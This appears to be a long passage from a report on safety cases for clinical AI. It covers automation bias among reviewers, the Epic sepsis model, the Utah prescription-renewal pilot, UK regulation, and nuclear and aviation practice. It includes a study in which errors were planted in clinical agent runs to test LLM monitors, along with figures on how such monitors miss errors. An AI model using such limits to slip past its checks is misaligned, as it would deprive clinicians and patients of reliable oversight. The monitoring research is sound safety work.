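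Researchers usually cannot count every error on real wards, but they can compare successive reviewers. At NYU Langone, a US hospital system, residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries, but the senior doctors who read the notes next found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital then linked every fact in a summary to its source. These links make checking easier, but they do not show what the summary leaves out.

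### Why reviewers miss errors

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, checking takes effort, and people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Long shifts, overconfidence in technology and diffusion of responsibility (each person assumes someone else has checked) also contribute, according to *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial of automation bias with ChatGPT. Explanations do not reliably prevent this deference. *AI Consilium* cites one study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the effect of biased advice, and another in which generated explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

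Hawkins and colleagues warn that people are poor at monitoring a system for long periods, especially if they seldom have to intervene, so reviewers may miss rare errors. The experiments can't show how severe this effect would be in a clinic because their errors were frequent. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust and then made 30% of the rest wrong, and the 2026 trial put errors in half of its cases. If a clinical tool is wrong once in 200 cases, its reviewer may see hundreds of correct results before the first mistake.

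Clinicians may therefore be worse at detecting errors on a ward than in an experiment. They could also be better, because on a ward they can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Which is true probably depends on the task, so a hospital needs to measure how well its own clinicians detect errors.

Time pressure affects whether review happens. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer correcting AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing them. The finding is based on an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations and a tool that compares drafts with real replies.

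Clinicians can ignore AI-generated drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of them. Use was higher for hospital summaries. Doctors included AI-generated text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Neither figure measures how often clinicians catch errors, since doctors may discard a safe draft because they dislike its style or keep a dangerous one because it reads well.

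### Taking over from the system

Some safety cases rely on a person to take control as well as to check results. A quick reaction is not enough for this. Drivers needed 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, and a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time. Hawkins and colleagues count the time until the person can operate the system safely.

In the cataract clinic, the equivalent is the time from the agent's alert to the nurse's first correct action. When a patient reports chest pain, the nurse has to notice the alert, open the record, find out what the patient said and check whether the agent has already told them to call 999. A log recording that nurses answer alerts within ten seconds would cover only the first step. The clinic could time the whole sequence in unannounced drills, including some at lunchtime and some with two alerts at once.

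Hawkins and colleagues also warn about loss of skill. Operators who rarely take over get little practice, and the cases they must take over tend to be difficult. A nurse who has handled only escalated calls for two years may be out of practice at questioning a patient who plays down a symptom. The clinic could reasonably have nurses make some of the routine calls themselves and assess their performance, but it would need to find out how much practice is enough.

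It must be clear who is in charge of the call during the transfer. If the agent stops asking questions when it sends an alert, but the nurse assumes it is still talking to the patient, nobody is handling the call. The clinic could make the agent responsible until the nurse accepts the call on screen, and alert a second nurse if nobody accepts within a set time. The nurse also needs to know why the agent raised the alert. Otherwise, she might cancel a correct one, an example of what Hawkins and colleagues call an unsafe override.

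### Stating the control as a claim

The claim that "a nurse reviews every call" is too vague to test. The safety case should name the errors the nurse must catch, what information she can see, how long she has, the detection rate it assumes and the evidence for that rate. The table gives these details for two errors by the hypothetical cataract agent, assuming the clinic gives nurses the transcript as well as the summary.

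| | Symptom is in the transcript but missing from the summary | Speech recogniser never transcribed the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| What the nurse sees | Summary and full transcript | Summary and transcript, neither of which mentions the symptom |
| Time allowed | Three minutes per call | Three minutes per call |
| Detection rate assumed | 80% | 0% |
| Evidence | Nurses caught 90 of 100 planted errors during normal work | None needed, because the case claims no protection |
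| Consequence for the argument | Review counts as a control | The clinic needs another control, such as listening to recordings |

If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 82% to 95%, so assuming 80% would be slightly cautious. To keep the errors reasonably rare, the clinic could plant one in every 50 calls. The test would then take 5,000 calls, or six months for a service that makes 10,000 calls a year. Someone would have to remove each planted error before it could affect a patient's care. If the clinic shortens the review time or changes the display, it should repeat the test.

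The assumed rate can change the conclusion of a safety case. Take a hypothetical mammography tool that suggests the wrong category for 2% of 10,000 scans, reviewed by radiologists who perform like the very experienced group in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment:

10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.455) = 109 wrong ratings that pass review

With inexperienced radiologists, about 160 wrong categories would pass review, whereas a safety case that assumed 90% detection would predict 20. Not every wrong category harms a patient, and the detection rate might differ when errors are this rare, but the hospital would need its own evidence before using the more favourable figure.

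### The reviewer as the person blamed

One objection to relying on human review is that it shifts blame to the reviewer. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. A clinician could face blame for following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

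Their proposed response is to model responsibility explicitly and include the model in the safety case. They distinguish four senses of the word:

- Role responsibility covers the duties and tasks that come with a job.
- Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome.
- Legal responsibility includes liability to pay compensation or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility means being answerable, so that others can reasonably ask for a justification. It does not automatically imply blame.

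People and institutions can have all four kinds of responsibility, but an AI system can have only causal responsibility. The team draws a diagram of who should do what, then adds guide words such as "late" or "insufficient" to show how each task might fail and who would answer for it.

Ryan and colleagues apply this to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The safety driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The diagram also shows Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its failure to monitor the driver's attention and the software's late warning, all of which made the driver's task harder.

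The clinical example is a tool under development that predicts complications of type 2 diabetes. In its training data, records from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by about 20 to one, and about 15% of values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the others. Nobody had collected the records to train AI, but a clinician who followed a wrong prediction would still be answerable for the treatment. Under the analysis, the developer therefore has the extra task of compensating for the bias, and the clinician has a reason to question predictions for deprived patients.

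The diagram addresses part of the objection. It can lead to a task being reassigned to someone able to do it, and it records what the reviewer could not reasonably have known. If the cataract clinic's safety case assumes that nurses will miss 20% of errors of a certain type, the clinic has accepted those misses in advance and will find it harder to blame the nurse for each one. But the diagram does not change the law, and the clinician in the diabetes example remains a potential liability sink. Ryan and colleagues report positive initial feedback from experts but have not tested the approach in a formal study or on a real safety case.

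### Adding automated monitoring

A hospital could also have a second system check the AI's work and alert a person to possible errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this on agents that read patient records and propose orders. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs by planting one error in each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the faulty runs and the correct originals.

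Judges that saw only an agent's final answer could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct runs as faulty. When they saw the full record of the agent's actions, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's conclusion faces the same limit.

Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that could read the patient's full record detected 97% of the planted errors. This figure probably overstates how well the combination would work in clinical use, because the checker tests for many of the same faults that Ghafouri planted. She had also used the checker to select the correct runs, so it could not raise false alarms on them. A hospital would need to test the combination on naturally occurring errors.

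Monitoring is weaker at detecting omissions in notes. Fox and colleagues' most sensitive method lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. It detected 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

Like the controls on prescribing errors, a monitor adds most when it catches what the reviewer misses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* treats this condition as decisive. The cataract clinic could test for it by running the monitor on the ten of its 100 planted errors that the nurses missed. If the monitor flagged six of them, the clinic would still have to show that nurses act on the flags. Clinicians in the *CARE* study apparently did not do so often enough to improve the final summaries.

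## What deployed systems have shown

Records from hospitals and clinics now provide some evidence of how AI systems, and the people who check them, perform in ordinary work, which studies using planted errors and simulated wards cannot settle. The evidence includes a well-known failure and some encouraging results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a major supplier of electronic patient records to US hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It also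 raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

In its documents, Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues measured. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had developed the model on records from three other health systems, so part of the gap was a failure to transfer to a new context. Another part probably came from the definition of sepsis, because Epic's developers had relied on billing codes while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria.

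For a safety case, the most important figure is the number of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. There were only 183, or 7% of all the sepsis cases. A hospital would want to claim that alerts lead to earlier treatment, and an alert can do this only if clinicians have not already acted.

A short silent trial would have exposed the problem. A hospital needs about 340 sepsis cases to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that the model catches. At Michigan's rates, collecting that many would take around 5,100 stays, or six weeks.

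Even a good result would not have lasted indefinitely, because the patients changed. Wong and colleagues later compared alerts at 24 US hospitals before and during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled without any change to the software. Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

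Epic has since redesigned the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of sepsis onset and was recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 67% figure describes the original version, so it should not be used to judge the current one. Hospitals that retrain the model still need to test it locally. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the original model's accuracy fell to roughly chance when they counted only the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. A hospital testing a retrained model should apply the same restriction, because otherwise it may credit the model with detecting sepsis that its doctors already suspected.

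### A false diagnosis of diabetes

In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London patient who did not have diabetes had received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. His general practice used an AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, to summarise documents for patient records. He had sought care for tonsillitis, but the summary in his record described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

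The practice had a human check. According to the NHS representative Fortune quoted, a staff member spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The representative described this as a one-off case of human error.

That description is accurate but omits that the software and the practice's procedures allowed one slip to put an invented disease into a medical record. Under a safety case claiming that "a member of staff reviews every summary", this review would have counted as a success until the last click. The claim needs to cover noticing the error, correcting it and filing the corrected version. The experiments on human review described earlier mostly measure whether reviewers notice errors.

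To protect the later steps, the software could have refused to file a draft until someone approved that exact version, and could have shown the reviewer what it was about to save. A conventional program could also have held back any new long-term diagnosis that did not appear in the source document. The hazard reached the screening service, and the last control was the patient himself. The invitation was harmless, but a false record of angina or diabetes could affect a later prescription.

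### Recalls and adverse-event reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more frequent among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation, although this association does not prove that validation would have prevented them.

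A recall is often a software correction and does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt. The timing of recalls is a reason for hospitals to monitor a product more closely in the first year after authorisation than in later years. The deployment safety case should name the person who receives recall notices and can switch the product off.

Adverse-event reports give more detail about how things go wrong. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices reported to the FDA. Most concerned the device, and the most common contributor was its input data, such as a poor image. About 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were roughly four times as likely to involve harm. A hazard analysis that begins with the algorithm's output would miss much of this, so the team should also cover image capture and what staff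 do with the result.

### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and comments on possible errors, but leaves every decision to the clinician. AI Consult shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for advice that the clinician may choose to read, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing.

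*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an assistant called AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

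This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because the patients were real and a comparison group worked in the same clinics at the same time. But the raters judged the clinicians' notes, so better record-keeping could account for some of the improvement. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly between the AI group (3.8%) and the comparison group (4.3%). OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested a tool based on its own model.

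The study also shows that a tool's benefit depends heavily on how well it is introduced. Penda found that it had to encourage clinicians to use the assistant, with peer support and feedback on how they responded to alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Another clinic could not assume the same benefit from the software without this support, so its safety case should treat the support as a risk control and track unresolved red alerts to check whether the control is working.

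### Utah's autonomous prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, with physicians' involvement decreasing in stages. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

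The pilot's limits resemble an operational domain model. Patients must be in Utah and pay $4 per renewal. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the pilot excludes injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and pain management. Healthesystems, however, includes pain and inflammation among the conditions the listed drugs treat. A safety case would have to resolve such differences by naming each permitted drug.

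Physician review has three stages:

1. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything to a pharmacy.
2. They review the next 1,000 afterwards.
3. The system then works alone and refers a case to a clinician when its own rules require it.

This account comes from Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the first stage as covering the first 250 patients, without dividing them by type of drug. If one count covers all drugs, the system could pass the first stage on blood pressure tablets and then renew antidepressants with little or no direct evidence.

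Even 250 reviews per group is a modest sample. If physicians found no dangerous renewals in 250 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they found none in all 1,250 reviews, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. The safety case should also specify beforehand how many errors would stop the system from advancing.

#### What the results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every recommendation:

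| The system's decision | Share of requests | The physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases, wanted more information in 9% |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases, thought the referral too cautious in 31% |

The system was ready to renew the drug in 72% of requests, and physicians agreed in 91% of those cases. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all requests, the physician wanted something else first, such as a laboratory result. The 6.5% figure is more useful than the agreement rate because these renewals would go straight to a pharmacy once physicians stopped reviewing in advance. Some might have been harmless, but a safety case would need to examine each one.

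The physicians based their judgements on information the system had gathered. They could notice a missing test result, but they were less likely to notice a new side effect that the system had not asked about. Utah's medical licensing board raised a similar concern in April, when it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, including for side effects and new drug interactions.

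Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

Later figures show a slow start. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic, drawing on an October report by the Utah radio station KUER. The system may be cautious, patients may have abandoned their requests, or both. Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. These results are encouraging, but they only support claims about a few hundred renewals under close supervision, and the system was designed to work without that supervision.

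### Keeping a safety case valid

Each of these deployments depended on assumptions that could stop being true. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance, such as the surge in sepsis alerts during the pandemic. To keep a safety case valid, the hospital has to list the most important assumptions and decide how it will notice if one fails. These usually concern the patients, the data that reach the system, how staff respond, and the software version.

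For each one, the safety case should state what the hospital will measure, what result will trigger a review, and who will respond and how. Deciding this in advance matters because a team that has come to depend on a product will find it easy to explain away a month of poor results.

The invented cataract service could apply this to the detection rate that its safety case assumes for nurses.

| Part of the plan | Entry in the safety case |
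|---|---|
| Assumption | Nurses catch at least 80% of symptoms that are in the transcript but missing from the summary |
| Measurement | 50 planted omissions each quarter, or one in every 50 calls |
| Threshold | Nurses miss ten or more of the 50 |
| Immediate response | The clinical safety officer stops counting nurse review as a control, and a second nurse listens to the recording of every "no concern" call |
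| Follow-up | The clinic looks for the cause, rechecks a sample of calls from that quarter, and ends the extra listening only after nurses pass a new test |

The threshold balances the risk of false alarms against the risk of overlooking a decline. If nurses still catch 90% of planted errors, as they did in the original test, they will miss ten or more by chance about once every 40 quarters. If their true rate has fallen to 70%, the test will trigger a review 96% of the time. But at 79%, just below the assumed rate, it would do so only a little more than half the time. The clinic could plant more errors to detect small declines, but this would mean more work for its staff.

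#### Planning for updates

Updates need a different mechanism because the manufacturer knows about them beforehand. Some models stay fixed after they reach the market, while others retrain in batches or continuously. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) explains that small changes to a retraining model or its inputs may have dramatic effects. Requiring a new authorisation for every change might lead manufacturers to put off useful corrections, but requiring none could let the product gradually become one that no regulator had examined.

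US law already allows predetermined change control plans, which are meant to avoid both outcomes. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the effects on risk. The regulator approves the plan in advance. Britain's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five shared principles for these plans in 2023.

For the cataract agent, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the speech recogniser on more accents. The new version would have to repeat the test of 300 emergency calls without a miss and do no worse with any group of speakers. Asking about a new symptom or giving advice on medicines would fall outside the plan, because either would change what the agent is for. A new base model would also fall outside it, unless the plan specified a full set of tests.

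Each update should always be compared with the version that the regulator first authorised. If the plan allows each update to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy relative to the previous version, ten updates could each pass and together lose ten points.

Even when a plan covers an update, the manufacturer should tell the clinic what has changed, and the clinic should check which of its own assumptions the change affects. For example, an update that shortens summaries could pass every accuracy test and still make omissions harder for nurses to notice.

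### What the UK National Commission recommends

Britain is now considering how to build this kind of monitoring into regulation. The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025, which published its report on 10 September 2026 (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). According to the report's foreword, people mostly debated how the health service should use AI rather than whether it should.

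The Commission's central conclusion is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's reasoning that most current rules suit products that change little, which regulators can judge in one assessment. AI products may change quickly, perform differently in different places, and depend on the people and workflows around them, as experience with the Epic model had largely shown years earlier.

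The report makes 44 recommendations. Mondaq divides them into lifecycle regulation (1 to 23), shared responsibility and safe management (24 to 34), and trust and transparency (35 to 44). Five bear directly on a deployment safety case:

| Recommendation | What it proposes | What a hospital could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Change control plans for adaptive devices, with limits on planned changes | Notice of which updates to expect |
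| 18 | Clear and, where appropriate, standard ways to report and share information | Evidence of failures at other hospitals |
| 28 | Contracts that divide responsibilities, including for risk controls | A named owner for each control |
| 30 | National guidance on readiness for AI, and a way to learn collectively | A standard for judging its own preparation |
| 33 | Staff training by healthcare providers | Better grounds for relying on human review |

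On lifecycle monitoring, the Commission also calls for more regular performance reports and for processes for manufacturers to disclose declining performance and emerging risks. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines. Some products could reach patients through staged authorisation. They would be used at first in partnership with providers that have shown they are ready, with extra risk controls while evidence accumulates. This resembles the staged review in Utah, but a regulator would oversee the product as well as the service.

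The Commission gives distinct duties to manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN reports its argument that clearer contracts could stop frontline staff who lack support from bearing all the responsibility for a product in use. In the diabetes case, such a contract might have made the supplier responsible for preventing the software from filing an uncorrected draft, and the practice responsible for giving staff enough uninterrupted time. It would have helped only if both had recognised the hazard when they signed it. The Commission also wants the health department to convene organisations across the UK so that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

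The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says that the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed implementation plan by spring 2027. The MHRA will also explore "master files", an optional way to document general-purpose models used in medical products. These could help with a gap in the cataract clinic's evidence, its lack of access to the supplier's records of how the base model was built and changed.

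### The limits of field data

Monitoring can only use failures that someone notices and reports. In the UK, staff and patients can report problems with medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians do not know it covers AI devices. HTN notes that the MHRA does not currently regulate voice tools as devices if they only transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. An invented diagnosis in such a summary may therefore never appear in device statistics.

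Errors that leave a visible trace are also more likely to be reported. The London patient learned of his false diagnosis because he received an invitation. If the software had instead left a real diagnosis out of his record, he would have received nothing and had little reason to ask. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly for omissions.

A count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many times people used the system. Five reported errors would be a rate of one in 2,000 if the system was used 10,000 times, but one in 200,000 if it was used a million times. In the recall study, 60 of 950 devices had recalls, but this does not give the risk to a patient, since one device may read a few hundred scans a year and another may read millions. Hospitals could supply much of the missing data by logging every use along with the software version.

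The number of renewals in Utah's pilot is known, but it is small. Even if the AI had completed 600 renewals without an adverse event, the true adverse event rate could be as high as one in 200, at 95% confidence. This assumes that Doctronic would have learned of every event. If it learned of only half, the limit would be about one in 100. Some harms, such as kidney damage from a drug that nobody was monitoring, might also take longer to appear than the pilot has been running.

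The pilot also lacks a comparison group, and ordinary care may be a lower standard than the pilot's critics assume. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition, but acknowledges that precise national data on this are limited. The AI would be no worse than clinicians on skipped laboratory checks if they also skipped a check in 6.5% of ordinary renewals, but much worse if they skipped one in 1%.

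Utah could find out by having independent physicians review a mix of AI and ordinary renewals without knowing which are which. Patients who choose a $4 online service may be younger or healthier than those who go to a clinic, so the reviewers would need to compare similar patients taking the same drugs. Random assignment, as at Penda, would account for these differences more reliably. A hospital system introducing a tool at several sites can get some of the same benefit by randomly choosing which sites start first and comparing them with those still waiting.

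## Safety cases in nuclear power, aviation, vehicles and other sectors

Other industries, most of which began using safety cases after a disaster, have had decades to work out who should write them, who should check them and how to keep them current.

### How accidents led to safety cases

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and revised it in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the history of safety cases in six British industries. It also describes an inquiry, opened in 1983, into whether Britain should build a reactor of American design. The inquiry took almost two years and relied largely on the safety case prepared before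 construction.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fires on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. According to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, the disaster exposed the weakness of relying on a list of prescribed safety measures. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases in his 1990 report. He thought a safety case should primarily assure the platform's own operator that it had examined the risks systematically, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes how Britain's safety regulator turned the recommendations into regulations.

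A fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987 and a collision at Clapham in 1988 changed how railway managers assessed risk. Privatisation then split the network among many companies, and regulations introduced in 1994 required safety cases, partly to coordinate safety among these companies. The company that controlled the track had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases. In 2006, new regulations replaced this system with safety certificates, which focus on how a company manages safety.

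The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996, when it revised Defence Standard 00-56. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduces guidance on how software can comply with a later version of the standard. The armed services learned to distinguish a safety case for a piece of equipment from a wider one for the operation that uses it. A hospital's deployment safety case relates to the manufacturer's case in much the same way.

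### Setting the goal and leaving the method open

Prescriptive regulation lists what operators must do, such as fitting a smoke detector in every cabin of an oil platform. Goal-based regulation sets a required result, such as ensuring that everyone aboard can escape a fire, and the operator chooses the measures and argues that they achieve it. For the invented cataract agent, a prescriptive rule might require the speech recogniser to be 95% accurate, while a goal-based rule might require the clinic to show that patients with urgent symptoms get care in time.

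The second rule would let the clinic combine software, nurses and recordings however worked best. It would also still apply if the technology changed, which is why regulators of fast-changing industries favour this approach. But someone has to judge the clinic's argument, which is harder than checking an accuracy figure.

British law supplies a general goal, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which Sujan and colleagues trace to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Regulators divide risks into three bands:

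- Unacceptable risks, which rule out operating the system.
- Tolerable risks, which an operator may accept only if reducing them further is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate.
- Negligible risks, which need no further action.

People still disagree about how to weigh the cost of safety measures against their benefits. British Rail calculated that fitting automatic train protection across the network would cost far more than its benefits were worth. Critics object that such calculations treat preventable deaths as acceptable.

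Goals can also leave companies unsure how much they must do to meet them. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a policy document for the nuclear industry, acknowledges that companies sometimes struggle to work out what the law requires and to show that they have met it, which can add cost and delay. Reviewers face a similar difficulty because every argument is different. Sujan and colleagues cite a US critic, Steinzor, who argued against bringing the British approach to the American petrochemical industry because the industry's regulator lacked the resources to review safety cases properly.

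### Nuclear power: review at every stage

In the UK, the company that holds a nuclear site's licence writes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses it. ONR's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), does not prescribe a format. ONR expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the case. They also have to use it, because its main purpose is to give them the information they need to manage the plant safely.

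The case must identify the plant's operating rules, which are the limits and conditions within which it may operate, and inspectors look for assurance that the company can trace each rule onto the plant itself. This requirement is particularly relevant to hospitals, and the cataract clinic could apply it to each row of its operational domain model. If the case assumes that a nurse is on duty, the software should not start a call when the rota shows no nurse on duty.

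A nuclear plant needs a valid safety case for each stage of its life, from design to decommissioning. Fuel-processing plants commonly run on non-radioactive material first, much as a hospital can run an AI system silently before clinicians see its output. Changes to an existing plant need their own justification, and the licence also requires periodic reviews, usually every ten years.

Independent assessors employed by the licence holder normally examine important safety cases before ONR does. ONR's inspectors use numerical benchmarks to guide their judgement. For someone living near a site, the annual risk of death from accidents there should be below one in 10,000, with an objective of one in a million. A licence holder that meets these benchmarks must still reduce risk further where that is reasonably practicable.

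#### How the regulator approaches AI

ONR has recently tried out these ideas on AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month exercise in which regulators and nuclear companies wrote mock safety arguments for machine-learning systems. Each argument had three main claims:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will continue to meet them.

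One proposed AI system would sort nuclear waste. Staff now identify certain items by eye and check them with a radiation detector, and no items have ended up in the wrong category. The AI would take over the visual identification, with a detection performance of about 80%, and a separate detector without AI would still check the radioactivity of each item the AI identified.

This is an example of defence in depth, the use of independent controls that back each other up. The radiation detector is a good second control because a misleading image does not affect its reading. But it checks only the items the AI picks out, so the safety argument also needs to cover what happens to the items the AI misses. Similarly, a blood test could check a clinical tool's output more independently than a second language model reading the same notes.

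Another system would examine X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a defect that required action, but only a periodic sample of those it cleared. The target is a 90% probability of detecting such defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. By the calculation used earlier for simulated calls, a team could meet it by testing 29 representative defects without a miss:

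0.9^29 = 0.047

This requirement is modest, since it would still allow the AI to miss one defect in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many defects the welders produce and what other checks exist. The developers also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the AI would flag a sound weld as defective.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems could not fit within existing regulation, though this is not a formal regulatory position. The exercise covered only systems that perform a single task and do not learn after installation, so it offers little direct guidance on language-model agents. ONR also summarises separate research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that a wide range of applications could succeed if AI worked alongside other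 technology.

The exercise produced advice on handling change. Not every modification requires a full new set of tests, so the company should have a method for deciding which evidence a change affects. Moving an AI system to a different use requires a new assessment, even if its function is similar. Companies may start with strict controls and relax some of them as they gather evidence, but only if the plant's design allows it.

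Legal responsibility stays with the nuclear company even when a supplier builds the AI, so the company needs enough expertise to question what the supplier provides. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer". ONR (2026) plans to review progress with its partners after a year. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a similar international exercise, in which participants developed a mock safety case for using AI to monitor power plants in real time.

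### Aviation: prescribed processes and numerical targets

An industry can be very safe without safety cases. Sujan and colleagues point out that civil aviation has extremely low accident rates even though aircraft certification does not require safety cases. They are more common in ground services such as air traffic control.

Aircraft manufacturers instead follow prescribed development processes and meet numerical targets. For a large airliner, a failure that could cause a catastrophic accident must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about once per billion flight hours. No single failure may cause such an accident, however unlikely that failure is. The limits are looser for less serious failures.

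Nobody can demonstrate the strictest target by flying, because it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the components and the way the design combines those components.

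Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could cause. They do not calculate a failure rate for it. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer has to verify many of them. The process relies on engineers being able to trace the code to its requirements and show that tests have exercised it thoroughly. In a neural network, most of the behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, so running every line of its code reveals little about how it will respond to a new image.

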